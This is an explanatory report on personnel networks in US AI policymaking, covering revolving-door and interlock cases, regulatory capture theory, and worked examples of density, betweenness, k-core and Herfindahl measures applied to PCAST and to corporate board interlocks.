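# Personnel Networks in AI Policymaking: How to Measure Their Concentration and Their Effects

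## What is a personnel network, and why might it matter for AI policy?

In December 2024, Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks and the firm kept investments in hundreds of technology companies with ties to AI while he worked on policy. He resigned in March 2026, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile of him by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

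A personnel network consists of people and organisations and the jobs, board seats, advisory posts and investments that connect them. For example, Sacks's roles connect the White House to Craft Ventures and the companies it invests in. Sociologists, economists and political scientists study such networks because the ties may change what governments decide, though mapping the ties is much easier than showing that they had any effect.

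### Three kinds of tie

An interlock is a tie between two organisations that forms when one person holds a role in both at the same time. Sacks created one by guiding policy while still a partner at Craft Ventures, as senators noted in a 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. They added that he had wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley.

The special government employee category made this possible. The U.S. Code defines a special government employee as an official who serves, with or without pay, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period. Conflict-of-interest rules are looser for these officials than for full-time staff. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* explained that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, but would have to stay out of matters that could affect them.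 The White House later loosened that requirement with ethics waivers, which Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called a "sham". In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Sacks how many days he had worked.

The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in government and jobs in the industries it governs. For example, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for the digital transition who became an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. Sriram Krishnan is a less clear case. He helped shape the Trump administration's AI action plan as a White House adviser, and in June 2026 he announced that he would leave to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping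 down*). Because the institution is not a regulated company, whether his move counts as an example of the revolving door probably depends on who funds the institution.

Ownership gives people a financial tie to a company, whether or not they work there. An official may hold shares in a firm that the government regulates. The state may also become an owner. When Krishnan's departure became public, Trump was considering whether the US government should take stakes in AI firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). An investment fund can also connect two organisations through different people, for instance when one partner sits on a company's board and another advises a ministry. A search for individuals with two jobs would miss this investor-level tie.

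Real cases mix these kinds of ties. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles about AI regulation and found ten revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of the ten, the official held a stake in a company while in public office. Their revolving-door category covers anyone who moves into a conflicting role, so their count includes some ownership ties. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of market concentration, separates the kinds more finely, with distinct codes in its dataset for employment, affiliation, ownership and investment.

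### Why AI policy raises the question

Few people run the leading AI companies, and those people move from one company to another. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps personnel movements linking about 60 named leaders to about 40 organisations. Those leaders account for the founding and staffing of nearly the whole commercial field. OpenAI is at the centre, as the place that most people left or joined. The network is small partly because the graph covers only people in key leadership roles. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) covers a much wider population, AI workers in three major markets. In its US network for 2022, large technology and platform firms are also prominent, alongside firms from many other sectors.

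The government side can rely on just as few people. For eight months of 2026, one person, then chief of staff Susie Wiles, coordinated the departments and agencies that handle AI for the White House. After staff upheavals, the administration had to fill what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called a void.

Officials also depend on industry for knowledge. Agencies often lack the expertise and resources to regulate a new technology, so they turn to experts in the regulated firms. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses this point to argue against writing any new AI statutes. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law. Birhane and colleagues have a similar worry but want stronger oversight. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation can therefore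 use the claim that industry has bent the rules, which is a reason to be careful about what would count as evidence for it.

Personnel ties are one channel of influence among several. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel for industry influence, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven the status that industry figures enjoy among officials. Job moves were not among the six channels mentioned most often.

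### Three accounts of what a tie does

Suppose an official with ties to AI companies takes part in a decision that those companies like. One explanation is that the ties influenced him. He might give a former colleague a meeting that a stranger would not get, do a favour for a firm whose shares he owns, or go easy on a firm because he hopes to work there. A firm can't promise him that job in a contract, so he has to judge his chances by whether firms have hired helpful officials in the past. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that implicit bargains of this kind are far more typical in the United States than bribes.

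If an official's connections influence policy, policy should move away from the connected firms' wishes once the official leaves, and it should move more on questions that affect those firms than on questions that affect their rivals. If the official favours a firm in the hope of a later job, the favours should come before the official leaves and go to the firm that ends up hiring them.

The expertise account starts from the fact that most people who understand AI work, or recently worked, in the industry. An adviser who has built or financed AI systems can tell a ministry which safety test is feasible. On this account, the government loses competence when that adviser leaves, so its rules arrive later, contain more technical mistakes and rely more on what companies submit. There is no reason to expect policy to shift for or against any particular firm, and an equally knowledgeable successor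 without industry ties should make up for the loss.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues, in Moss and Carpenter's summary, that regulators in a complex field may make decisions that favour industry even when they sincerely pursue the public interest, because they need information that only business has. He adds that the result can be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. An industry-friendly decision is therefore weak evidence that influence, rather than the need for expertise, explains it.

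Under selection, people get posts because of views they already hold, so their ties don't cause the policy. A president who wants light regulation might pick an investor who agrees, and one who wants mandatory testing might pick someone from a safety research group. Policy should change little when the official leaves, because the same president appoints a like-minded successor. If it does change, the reason should be that the president changed their mind, possibly before the official left. Evidence from mine safety suggests that the appointing politicians can matter. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected enforcement over and above the influence of industry.

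All three accounts could apply to one person, such as an investor whom the president chose for his opinions, who knows the technology and who owns shares in it. One departure provides little evidence of how much each factor contributes. Sacks resigned in March 2026 and Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June, so a change in White House AI policy that summer could result from either departure or from something else. Selection also creates a statistical problem, because officials with ties differ from other officials before they make any decisions.

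### Regulatory capture

The influence account has a long history in economics. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. He listed four things that industries want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and price-fixing. In his account, industries succeed because a compact group of producers can act together more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs for politicians after they leave politics among the tools that organised groups use.

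Much later work copied Stigler's method. He tested whether economic interests predicted the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways ran longer hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These three variables account for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But good roads are also a public-interest reason to permit heavy trucks, and the data include nothing on who met whom or who worked where.

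Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though the idea now goes by that name. Economists later modelled the regulator as a middle layer between government and firm, with information about the firm that the government lacks. A firm can then gain by getting the regulator to withhold that information. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed this work, along with models of revolving doors, lobbying through information and coercive pressure, and concluded that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce.

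The most demanding definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture, for them, covers both an outcome and the process that leads to it: rules, as written or as applied, keep shifting from serving the public to serving the companies they govern. The shift must also come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

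- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Let *B* be a regulation's benefits, *K* its costs and *C* the loss due to capture. Leaving aside a minimum margin they allow for, capture is weak when *B* − *K* − *C* is above zero and strong when it is below. Suppose a testing rule prevents harm worth 100 and costs 60. If lobbying causes a loss of 30, the public still gains 10, and it makes sense to repair the rule. If lobbying causes a loss of 50, the public loses 10 and would do better with no rule or a new one. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

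A personnel tie satisfies none of the three conditions. It shows that an industry had an opportunity to influence policy, which bears on the third condition but doesn't establish intent or action. Carpenter and Moss compare diagnosing capture to a murder inquiry, where a bitter argument between father and son days before the father's death makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him. An industry's support for a regulation is also poor evidence of capture, because every regulation benefits someone financially. Historians long blamed incumbent broadcasters for the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to open more of the spectrum, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of improper pressure in the historical record. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

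The AI literature has not yet met this standard. Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their counts also vary with the source of the articles. Lobbying appears in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The two annotators of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles before discussing their disagreements.

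One objection to Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture is that it is too strict, because intent is hard to prove. They accept that researchers using it may miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common error. Their definition also covers groups other than companies. Labour unions or activists may value an outcome such as safety more than the public does, and could bend regulation toward it. A network that favours strict AI safety rules therefore has to be judged by the same test as one that favours light regulation.

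### When officials come to share the industry's view

Regulatory capture can happen without a favour or a job. The sociologist Wendy Li was a special assistant in the office of the US Trade Representative from 2015 to 2017, where she scheduled the general counsel's meetings and got to know the lobbyists who asked for them. When she later called those lobbyists for her research, they willingly explained their strategies (Dayen 2023). *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li 2023) draws on this to describe how rules favourable to technology companies entered trade agreements. The "third face" is the power to shape what people take for granted, which political theorists sometimes distinguish from winning an open dispute and from keeping a question off the agenda. Li argues that lobbyists promoted a way of seeing digital trade until it looked like a consensus, and officials could then advance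 the industry's agenda while believing that they served the public.

Her evidence of the industry's intent, the point Carpenter and Moss find hardest, is unusually direct because the lobbyists described it themselves. Her evidence of effect is weaker, since lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success, and all of her evidence comes from one area of policy. Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown find a similar process among antitrust experts, in work summarised in ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture*. Their surveys of the public and of antitrust lawyers suggest that the prevailing legal standard pushes aside things the public cares about, such as layoffs.

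A shared outlook makes the departure test harder to interpret. If a whole office holds the same view, one official's exit changes little, as would also be expected under selection. The two explanations differ because Li traces the view to lobbyists, whereas under selection the officials brought it with them. A shared view can still lose influence. In late 2023, President Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, told the World Trade Organization that the United States no longer supported a digital trade proposal it had once led. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) connects this episode with Li's findings.

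### Which outcomes to measure

AI safety policy means the government rules, tests, standards and institutions meant to limit serious harm from advanced AI. To link it to a personnel network, a researcher needs outcomes that someone else could check. These include the date a president signs or revokes an order, whether a law requires companies to test models before release, and which chips and countries an export rule covers. A researcher can also track an agency's yearly budget and changes to the text of its mandate.

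Drafts are also useful because they show what changed before the final decision. Birhane and colleagues describe how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker at each stage of drafting, until its human-rights protections became optional. Researchers would learn more by comparing changes like these with a record of who joined or left the drafting between versions than by reading the final text alone.

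The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that there would be no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Inaction is hard to study because a rule that nobody wrote has no date, so researchers cannot compare conditions before and after it. For a delayed measure such as the UK's AI bill, a researcher would have to find similar bills that began at about the same time and check whether they moved faster.

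## How is the concentration of a personnel network measured?

A researcher who has found a checkable policy outcome still has to describe the network that may have influenced it. Calling a network "small" or "close-knit" isn't enough, because two people can look at the same list of names and disagree about whether the label fits. Researchers who study elites usually decide whom to include, record which organisations each person belongs to, work out the ties from that record and calculate summary numbers. Their choices about whom and what to record often affect the result more than their choice of formula does.

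A convenient example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of volunteers from outside the federal government who advise the White House. Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026. In *White House Announces PCAST Members*, Taylor (2026) counted one university scientist, the physicist John Martinis, and found that almost all the others were current or former chief executives of large technology companies.

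### Who belongs in the study

A boundary rule states which people and organisations a study includes. Researchers can include everyone who holds certain posts, everyone who took part in a certain decision, or everyone whom well-informed people name as influential. They can also start from one organisation and follow its ties outward.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) defines an "AI executive elite" of 19 people by the positions they held. Pérez-Urbina included the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and of the five companies with the largest market shares in generative AI models (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). From the ten largest venture capital firms by assets, he included the managing partners of those that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He also added Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and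 Elon Musk of xAI by name, because of their public profiles and their involvement in AI.

Only three people are both in this elite and on PCAST: Zuckerberg, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump left Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman off the council, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Pérez-Urbina's rule leaves out Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who are all on the council. Together the two lists hold 29 people, about a tenth of whom appear on both. The measured concentration of "the AI elite" could easily differ between the two lists.

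Small changes to a rule can matter too. If Pérez-Urbina had taken the top three companies by market share instead of the top five, OpenAI and Anthropic would have dropped out, along with Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All five venture capitalists would also have dropped out, because they qualified only through investments in those two companies. The elite would have shrunk from 19 people to 12.

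People inside the same boundary may disagree. Pérez-Urbina scored 14 texts by seven members of the elite he studied for their trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily in the opposite direction.

A rule that follows ties outward needs a stopping point. In Who Rules America's *Interlocking Directorates*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff starts from Citigroup, the largest US commercial bank in 2005. Thirteen people linked it to the boards of 25 other corporations. The directors of those 25 also sat on the boards of another 214. Stopping after one step gives a network of 26 corporations, and after two, 240.

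Researchers studying AI policy also have to choose between bodies that advise and bodies that decide. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October 2026, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force consists of cabinet officials, other Trump appointees and White House staff, and PCAST was due to advise it, according to *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A study limited to the task force would include none of the 13 advisers. A study limited to White House staff would lose David Sacks after he resigned in March 2026, although he still co-chaired PCAST that November.

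### From memberships to ties

Once the researcher has a boundary, they build an affiliation network, a table *B* with a row for each person and a column for each organisation. A cell holds 1 if the person has a role in the organisation and 0 if not. Here is *B* for five members of PCAST and five organisations.

| | PCAST | Meta | Oracle | Andreessen Horowitz | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
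| Zuckerberg | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ellison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Catz | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Huang | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in 2008 he joined the board of Facebook, now Meta. The table is based on the assumption that he still held the Meta seat in March 2026.

The sociologist Ronald Breiger pointed out in 1974 that a table like this contains two networks, one of people who share organisations and one of organisations that share people. Each is a projection of *B*. To find the tie between two people, multiply their entries in each column and add up the results. For Andreessen and Zuckerberg, this gives (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) = 2, because they share PCAST and Meta. Doing the same for every pair amounts to multiplying *B* by its transpose, *B*ᵀ, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped:

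*P* = *BB*ᵀ, where *P*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *B*ᵢₖ*B*ⱼₖ

The result for the five people is below. The diagonal holds the number of organisations each person belongs to.

| | Andreessen | Zuckerberg | Ellison | Catz | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zuckerberg | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellison | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Catz | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Huang | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying in the reverse order, *B*ᵀ*B*, gives the network of organisations. PCAST shares two people with Meta, two with Oracle, one with Andreessen Horowitz and one with Nvidia. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have Andreessen in common. No other pair shares anyone.

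A projection loses information. Three people who are all tied to one another may sit on a single committee, or each pair may share a different board, and the projection looks the same in both cases. It therefore makes sense to keep *B* and check it whenever a cluster looks interesting.

### Density

Density is the share of possible ties that exist. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so if *m* pairs have a tie, the density is 2*m*/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

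Five people form ten pairs. With PCAST in the table, all ten pairs have a tie and the density is 1, the highest possible value. Without PCAST, the same people in the same jobs have only two ties, Andreessen with Zuckerberg through Meta and Ellison with Catz through Oracle, and the density is 0.2.

The difference arises because each committee in the table creates a clique, a group in which everyone has a tie to everyone else. The 13 members of PCAST produce 78 ties, and a full council of 24 would produce 276. The ties from a large committee can therefore outnumber every other kind, even if its members hardly know one another. Treating two members as connected assumes contact that may not have happened. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and the staff of a federally funded research institute largely write its reports, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes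 9 tech billionaires*. The administration also cancelled the council's meeting on 6 November 2026, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*.

Dropping the committee would discard a real connection to the White House. An alternative is to weight each tie by 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of members in the organisation, so that larger organisations create weaker ties. In the example, PCAST has five listed members and adds a quarter to each pair, while Meta and Oracle have two each and add one. Andreessen and Zuckerberg then have a tie of 1.25, as do Ellison and Catz, and the other eight pairs have 0.25. If all 13 members of PCAST were in the table, it would add only a twelfth to each pair.

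The small table is also very sensitive to errors. If Andreessen had left Meta's board, only the Oracle pair would remain after excluding PCAST, so one wrong cell would have doubled the measured density. Such errors are common in public records of jobs and board seats.

Domhoff's Citigroup network shows a similar effect on a larger scale. Without Citigroup, the 25 corporations have 37 of 300 possible ties, a density of about 0.12. Including Citigroup adds 25 ties, because the boundary rule limits the network to corporations that share a director with it. The density rises to 62 of 325 possible ties, or 0.19.

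Density is a poor way to compare networks of different sizes. People can hold only so many posts, so each person's number of ties tends to stay limited, while the number of possible ties grows roughly with the square of the network's size. A national elite of 10,000 people will therefore nearly always have a lower density than a council of 13.

### Betweenness and cores

Density describes a network as a whole, while betweenness measures how often a particular person or organisation lies on the shortest paths between others. For each pair *s* and *t*, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between them, and σₛₜ(*v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is the sum of σₛₜ(*v*)/σₛₜ over all pairs that don't include *v*.

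When PCAST is in the table, all five people have a betweenness of zero, because each is directly tied to all the others. The four organisations other than PCAST form six pairs. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have a direct tie, and the shortest path between each of the other five pairs runs through PCAST. PCAST therefore has a betweenness of 5 out of a possible 6, and the other organisations each have zero.

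That score does not by itself establish that PCAST brokers between companies, because it assumes that information travels along the shortest path and that no other route exists. Huang and Ellison could phone each other, and one call recorded as a tie between Nvidia and Oracle would lower PCAST's score to 4. Betweenness can change a lot when the records miss a few ties, especially in a sparse network.

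Domhoff instead treats a company as central if it has many interlocks with companies that themselves have many. On this basis, the food company Sara Lee could be among the most central organisations in one study, although it was only about the hundredth-largest US company. Researchers should say which kind of centrality they mean, since a company can score high on one kind and low on another.

A k-core is the largest part of a network in which everyone has ties to at least *k* others in that part. Researchers find it by removing everyone with fewer than *k* ties, recounting the remaining ties, and repeating until no one left has fewer than *k*. The recounting distinguishes this measure from a simple count of ties.

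Domhoff lists every tie among the 25 corporations, so this can be worked out by hand for *k* = 3. The first round removes the 12 corporations with one or two ties. Halliburton starts with five ties, one more than Comcast, but loses three of them in the first round, so it is removed in the second, along with Target, Time Warner, Raytheon and Schlumberger. The remaining eight corporations form two groups of four. One group is Aetna, American Airlines, Comcast and Electronic Data Systems, and the other is Alcoa, Johnson & Johnson, Lucent and PepsiCo. Each corporation is tied to every other in its group, and only two ties connect the groups. No corporations would remain at *k* = 4.

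Either group of four boards could result from one director who sat on all four, or from six directors who each sat on a different pair. In the first case, the "core" is a single person. Telling the two cases apart requires the original table of which people sat on which boards.

The sociologists Christoph Ellersgaard and Anton Larsen applied k-cores to the members of more than 5,000 Danish boards, committees, councils and other bodies, and found a core of 423 people. Their boundary rule was very broad, so who ended up in the core depended mostly on the method rather than on a prior idea of who is powerful. They also gave less weight to ties from large bodies. Without an adjustment like this, PCAST's 13 members would form a 12-core just by being on the council, and a study of AI policy would identify them as an inner circle as soon as they were appointed.

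A k-core identifies people whose memberships overlap heavily, but showing that they get their way takes other evidence. The method can also miss powerful people, because someone who influences a minister through one private friendship has a single tie and is removed in the first round.

### The Herfindahl index

Another way to describe concentration is to ask how evenly seats are spread among groups. Economists use the Herfindahl index for this, mostly to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. If group *i* holds a share *s*ᵢ of the seats, the index is

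*H* = Σ *s*ᵢ²

*H* is also the probability that two seats drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to the same group. It equals 1 if one group has every seat and 1/*N* if *N* groups have equal shares.

PCAST's 13 first members look widely dispersed or very concentrated depending on how the researcher groups them. They come from 12 employers or main companies, since Ellison and Catz are both from Oracle. The index by employer is (2² + 11 × 1²)/13² = 15/169, or 0.089, which is close to the lowest possible value and equivalent to about 11 employers of equal size. The index by sector, with 12 members in business and one at a university, is (12² + 1²)/13² = 145/169, or 0.858.

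Merging groups never lowers the index, because combining shares *a* and *b* replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which is larger by 2*ab*. An index with only two groups can't fall below 0.5, so part of the gap between 0.089 and 0.858 comes from the number of groups alone. The council could also reasonably be divided by doctorate or gender. FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, counted four members with doctorates and two women.

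| How the 13 members are grouped | Sizes of the groups | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| By employer or main company | 2, and eleven groups of 1 | 0.089 |
| AI industry and its investors, or other | 8 and 5 | 0.527 |
| With or without a doctorate | 4 and 9 | 0.574 |
| Women or men | 2 and 11 | 0.740 |
| University or business | 1 and 12 | 0.858 |

For AI safety policy, the split between the AI industry and everyone else is probably the most relevant, because safety rules would affect those companies directly, but it is also the hardest to code. The eight from the AI industry are Andreessen, Zuckerberg, Brin, Ellison, Catz, Huang, Su and Michael Dell, whose companies fund AI, build it or sell the equipment and computing it runs on. Jacob DeWitte's company, Oklo, plans nuclear reactors that could power data centres, and counting him would raise the index to 0.574. A researcher should fix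 rules for such cases before seeing how they affect the result.

The index doesn't show which group dominates. Twelve professors and one executive would also score 0.858. Under President Biden, 19 of PCAST's 28 members were academic researchers, which gives 0.564 when everyone else is counted as a single group. Trump's first-term council was split almost evenly and scored 0.502, so it was slightly less concentrated. The index doesn't distinguish a network that favours safety rules from one that favours light regulation, and a score is meaningful only if the groups are named.

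### Concentrated compared with what?

Researchers judge whether these numbers are high or low by comparing the observed network with a baseline, because some overlap will occur whenever people hold several posts. The baseline may be the same network in an earlier period, the network of a similar body elsewhere, or a randomised network called a null model.

A common null model randomises who belongs to which organisation, while keeping each person's number of posts and each organisation's number of members the same. A program picks two people and two organisations, where each person belongs to just one of the organisations and not the same one, and swaps their memberships. After thousands of swaps, it records the density, or another measure the researcher wants to test, and repeats the process to build up a range of random values. If the observed value is higher than nearly all of them, chance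 and the fixed totals alone are unlikely to explain it. Researchers often report the gap as a z-score, which is the observed value minus the random average, divided by the standard deviation of the random values.

The five-person example fails this test. All five people are members of PCAST, so no swap can change that column, and every shuffled table has all ten ties. Without PCAST, the four companies have two, two, one and one members, and only Andreessen has two posts, so every possible rearrangement has exactly two ties. Because the totals fix the number of ties in both cases, the table can't contain more overlap than chance would produce, however suggestive the names are.

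Larger tables can give meaningful results, but the researcher still has to decide which random rearrangements to allow. If a shuffle can put Martinis on Oracle's board and Ellison in a physics department, the real network will look surprisingly clustered simply because executives mostly serve on corporate boards. Allowing swaps only among executives would be a stricter test. The researcher faces a similar choice when comparing a council with a pool of people who could have been given seats. Having two members from Oracle is much more surprising if the pool is all American scientists and executives than if it is a short list of technology billionaires.

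Earlier councils are the obvious baseline for the make-up of PCAST. Taylor counted eight university scientists among the 15 people who served on it in Trump's first term. Scientific American left out the chair and counted seven academics among 13. The share is just over half either way, but even the baseline needs a rule for whom to count. Taylor found a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The industry members of earlier councils tended to be heads of research and chief technology officers, and only two of the seven in Trump's first term were chief executives.

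Suppose that each of the 13 seats in 2026 had gone to a university scientist with probability 8/15, independently of the others. The probability of one or none would be

(7/15)¹³ + 13 × (8/15) × (7/15)¹² ≈ 0.0008

or about 8 in 10,000. This treats 8/15 as a known rate, though it comes from only 15 people. A more cautious calculation puts both councils together, 28 people of whom nine were university scientists, and deals them at random into groups of 15 and 13. The smaller group would then get one or none about 13 times in 1,000. That is still unlikely, but roughly 16 times as likely as the first figure suggests.

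Either way, the council's composition changed by more than chance would easily explain. The calculations don't measure whether PCAST's advice affected policy, and they don't separate influence from selection. Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy at Rice University, told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, which fits selection.

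The comparison also depends on the date of the count. Trump's first-term council began in October 2019, when the White House named seven members, only one of whom, the Berkeley chemist K. Birgitta Whaley, worked at a university. Thomas and Ambrose (2019) described the seven as having substantial experience in industrial research, AI and quantum information science. Seven of the eight others who served were university scientists. A random draw of seven from the eventual 15 would include at most one university scientist less than 1% of the time. The order of appointment wasn't random, and the first announcement was a very poor guide to the council's final balance.

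The same could happen again. The March 2026 announcement promised more members "in the near future", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) had allowed for up to 24 from industry, academia and government, which leaves 11 seats. In late October 2026, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still referred to Trump appointing "the first members". Press reports of the cancelled November meeting named only members from the March list, which fits with the seats still being empty but doesn't prove it. If university scientists took all 11 seats, the council would split 12 to 12 and its index by university or business would drop from 0.858 to 0.5. If business took them all, the index would rise to 0.92.

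## What have studies of company boards and lobbyists found?

More than a century ago, Congress asked whether overlapping posts gave a few New York bankers too much power. Most of what researchers know about the effects of personnel networks comes from later studies of company boards. Fewer studies cover lobbyists and officials.

### The money trust and Section 8

In 1912, a House subcommittee chaired by Arsène Pujo of Louisiana began to investigate the "money trust", a small group of Wall Street bankers who supposedly controlled the country's credit. Its 1913 report counted the seats that partners and directors of J.P. Morgan & Co., First National Bank, National City Bank, Guaranty Trust and Bankers Trust held on the boards of large companies.

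| Kind of company | Companies | Seats | Resources or capitalisation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | 2,679 |
| Insurance | 10 | 30 | 2,293 |
| Transport | 32 | 105 | 11,784 |
| Producing and trading | 24 | 63 | 3,339 |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | 2,150 |
| Total | 112 | 341 | 22,245 |

The committee started from five chosen institutions and traced only their direct ties, so those five were certain to appear at the centre. Its totals also included a company's full value whether the bankers held one seat on its board or several. They held three on average, enough to inform and persuade the other directors but rarely to outvote them.

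The lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, made the findings famous. *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) opens with his view that interlocking directorates are "the root of many evils". Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914, prohibits anyone from serving as a director of two competing companies, and since 1990 it has covered senior officers too. In 2025 it applied to companies with more than $51.4 million in assets, with exemptions where the competing sales are small.

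A court applying Section 8 doesn't have to find that competition suffered. In a 1953 case against the retailer Sears, Roebuck, a judge explained that Congress wanted to remove the opportunity or temptation to break antitrust law. Under Section 8, a tie is therefore enough to justify action, whereas under Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture it is only a sign of opportunity. Both positions are reasonable. A company loses little by giving up a board seat, and collusion is hard to prove, so a blanket ban can make sense even if most interlocks are harmless. For the same reason, the ban isn't evidence that a typical interlock does harm.

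Section 8 is also much narrower than the inquiry that preceded it. It doesn't cover ties between a buyer and a seller, so it would not stop a banker from joining the board of a railway that borrowed from his bank. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Section 8's terms don't apply to banks. Enforcement has been light. The government brought fewer than 25 cases in the first 50 years, and the usual remedy is for the director to resign. Google's chief executive left Apple's board in 2009 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) objected. Miles and colleagues note that the FTC also raised concerns in January 2025 about a director who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI.

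### Do interlocks do anything?

Early researchers mostly took the importance of interlocks for granted. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the leaders of corporations, government and the military formed one overlapping group, and pointed to corporate boards as a place where its members met. Domhoff extended the idea to foundations, think tanks and policy discussion groups, where he thinks business leaders work out shared positions before approaching the government.

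Michael Useem gave the argument a clearer mechanism in *The Inner Circle* (1984), a study of American and British companies. Most directors sat on one board, but Useem found that the few who sat on many were unusually active in public service and looked beyond their own company's interests. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) summarises how he thought newcomers joined this group. An established member noticed a promising new director, recommended him to other boards, suggested government and civic posts, and steered him toward suitable political views. If Useem is right, the network partly creates its members' shared opinions, rather than only selecting people who already hold them.

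Critics questioned whether interlocks matter. A company may invite a banker onto its board because it needs a loan, and the banker may accept for the fee or the prestige. Neither motive implies that one company influences the other. The sociologist Donald Palmer studied interlocks that ended by accident, for instance because a director died, and found that companies usually did not form a new tie to the same firm. That is hard to explain if the ties were important channels of coordination.

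Mark Mizruchi reviewed the dispute in *What Do Interlocks Do?* (1996) and concluded that interlocks help to explain some corporate behaviour, but not all. His research had found that companies whose executives sat on the same bank boards tended to give to similar political candidates. Gerald Davis had studied the spread of the "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover more expensive. He found that a company that shared a director with one earlier adopter was about 60% more likely to adopt a pill in a given period than a company with no such tie. Ties to three earlier adopters more than doubled the rate.

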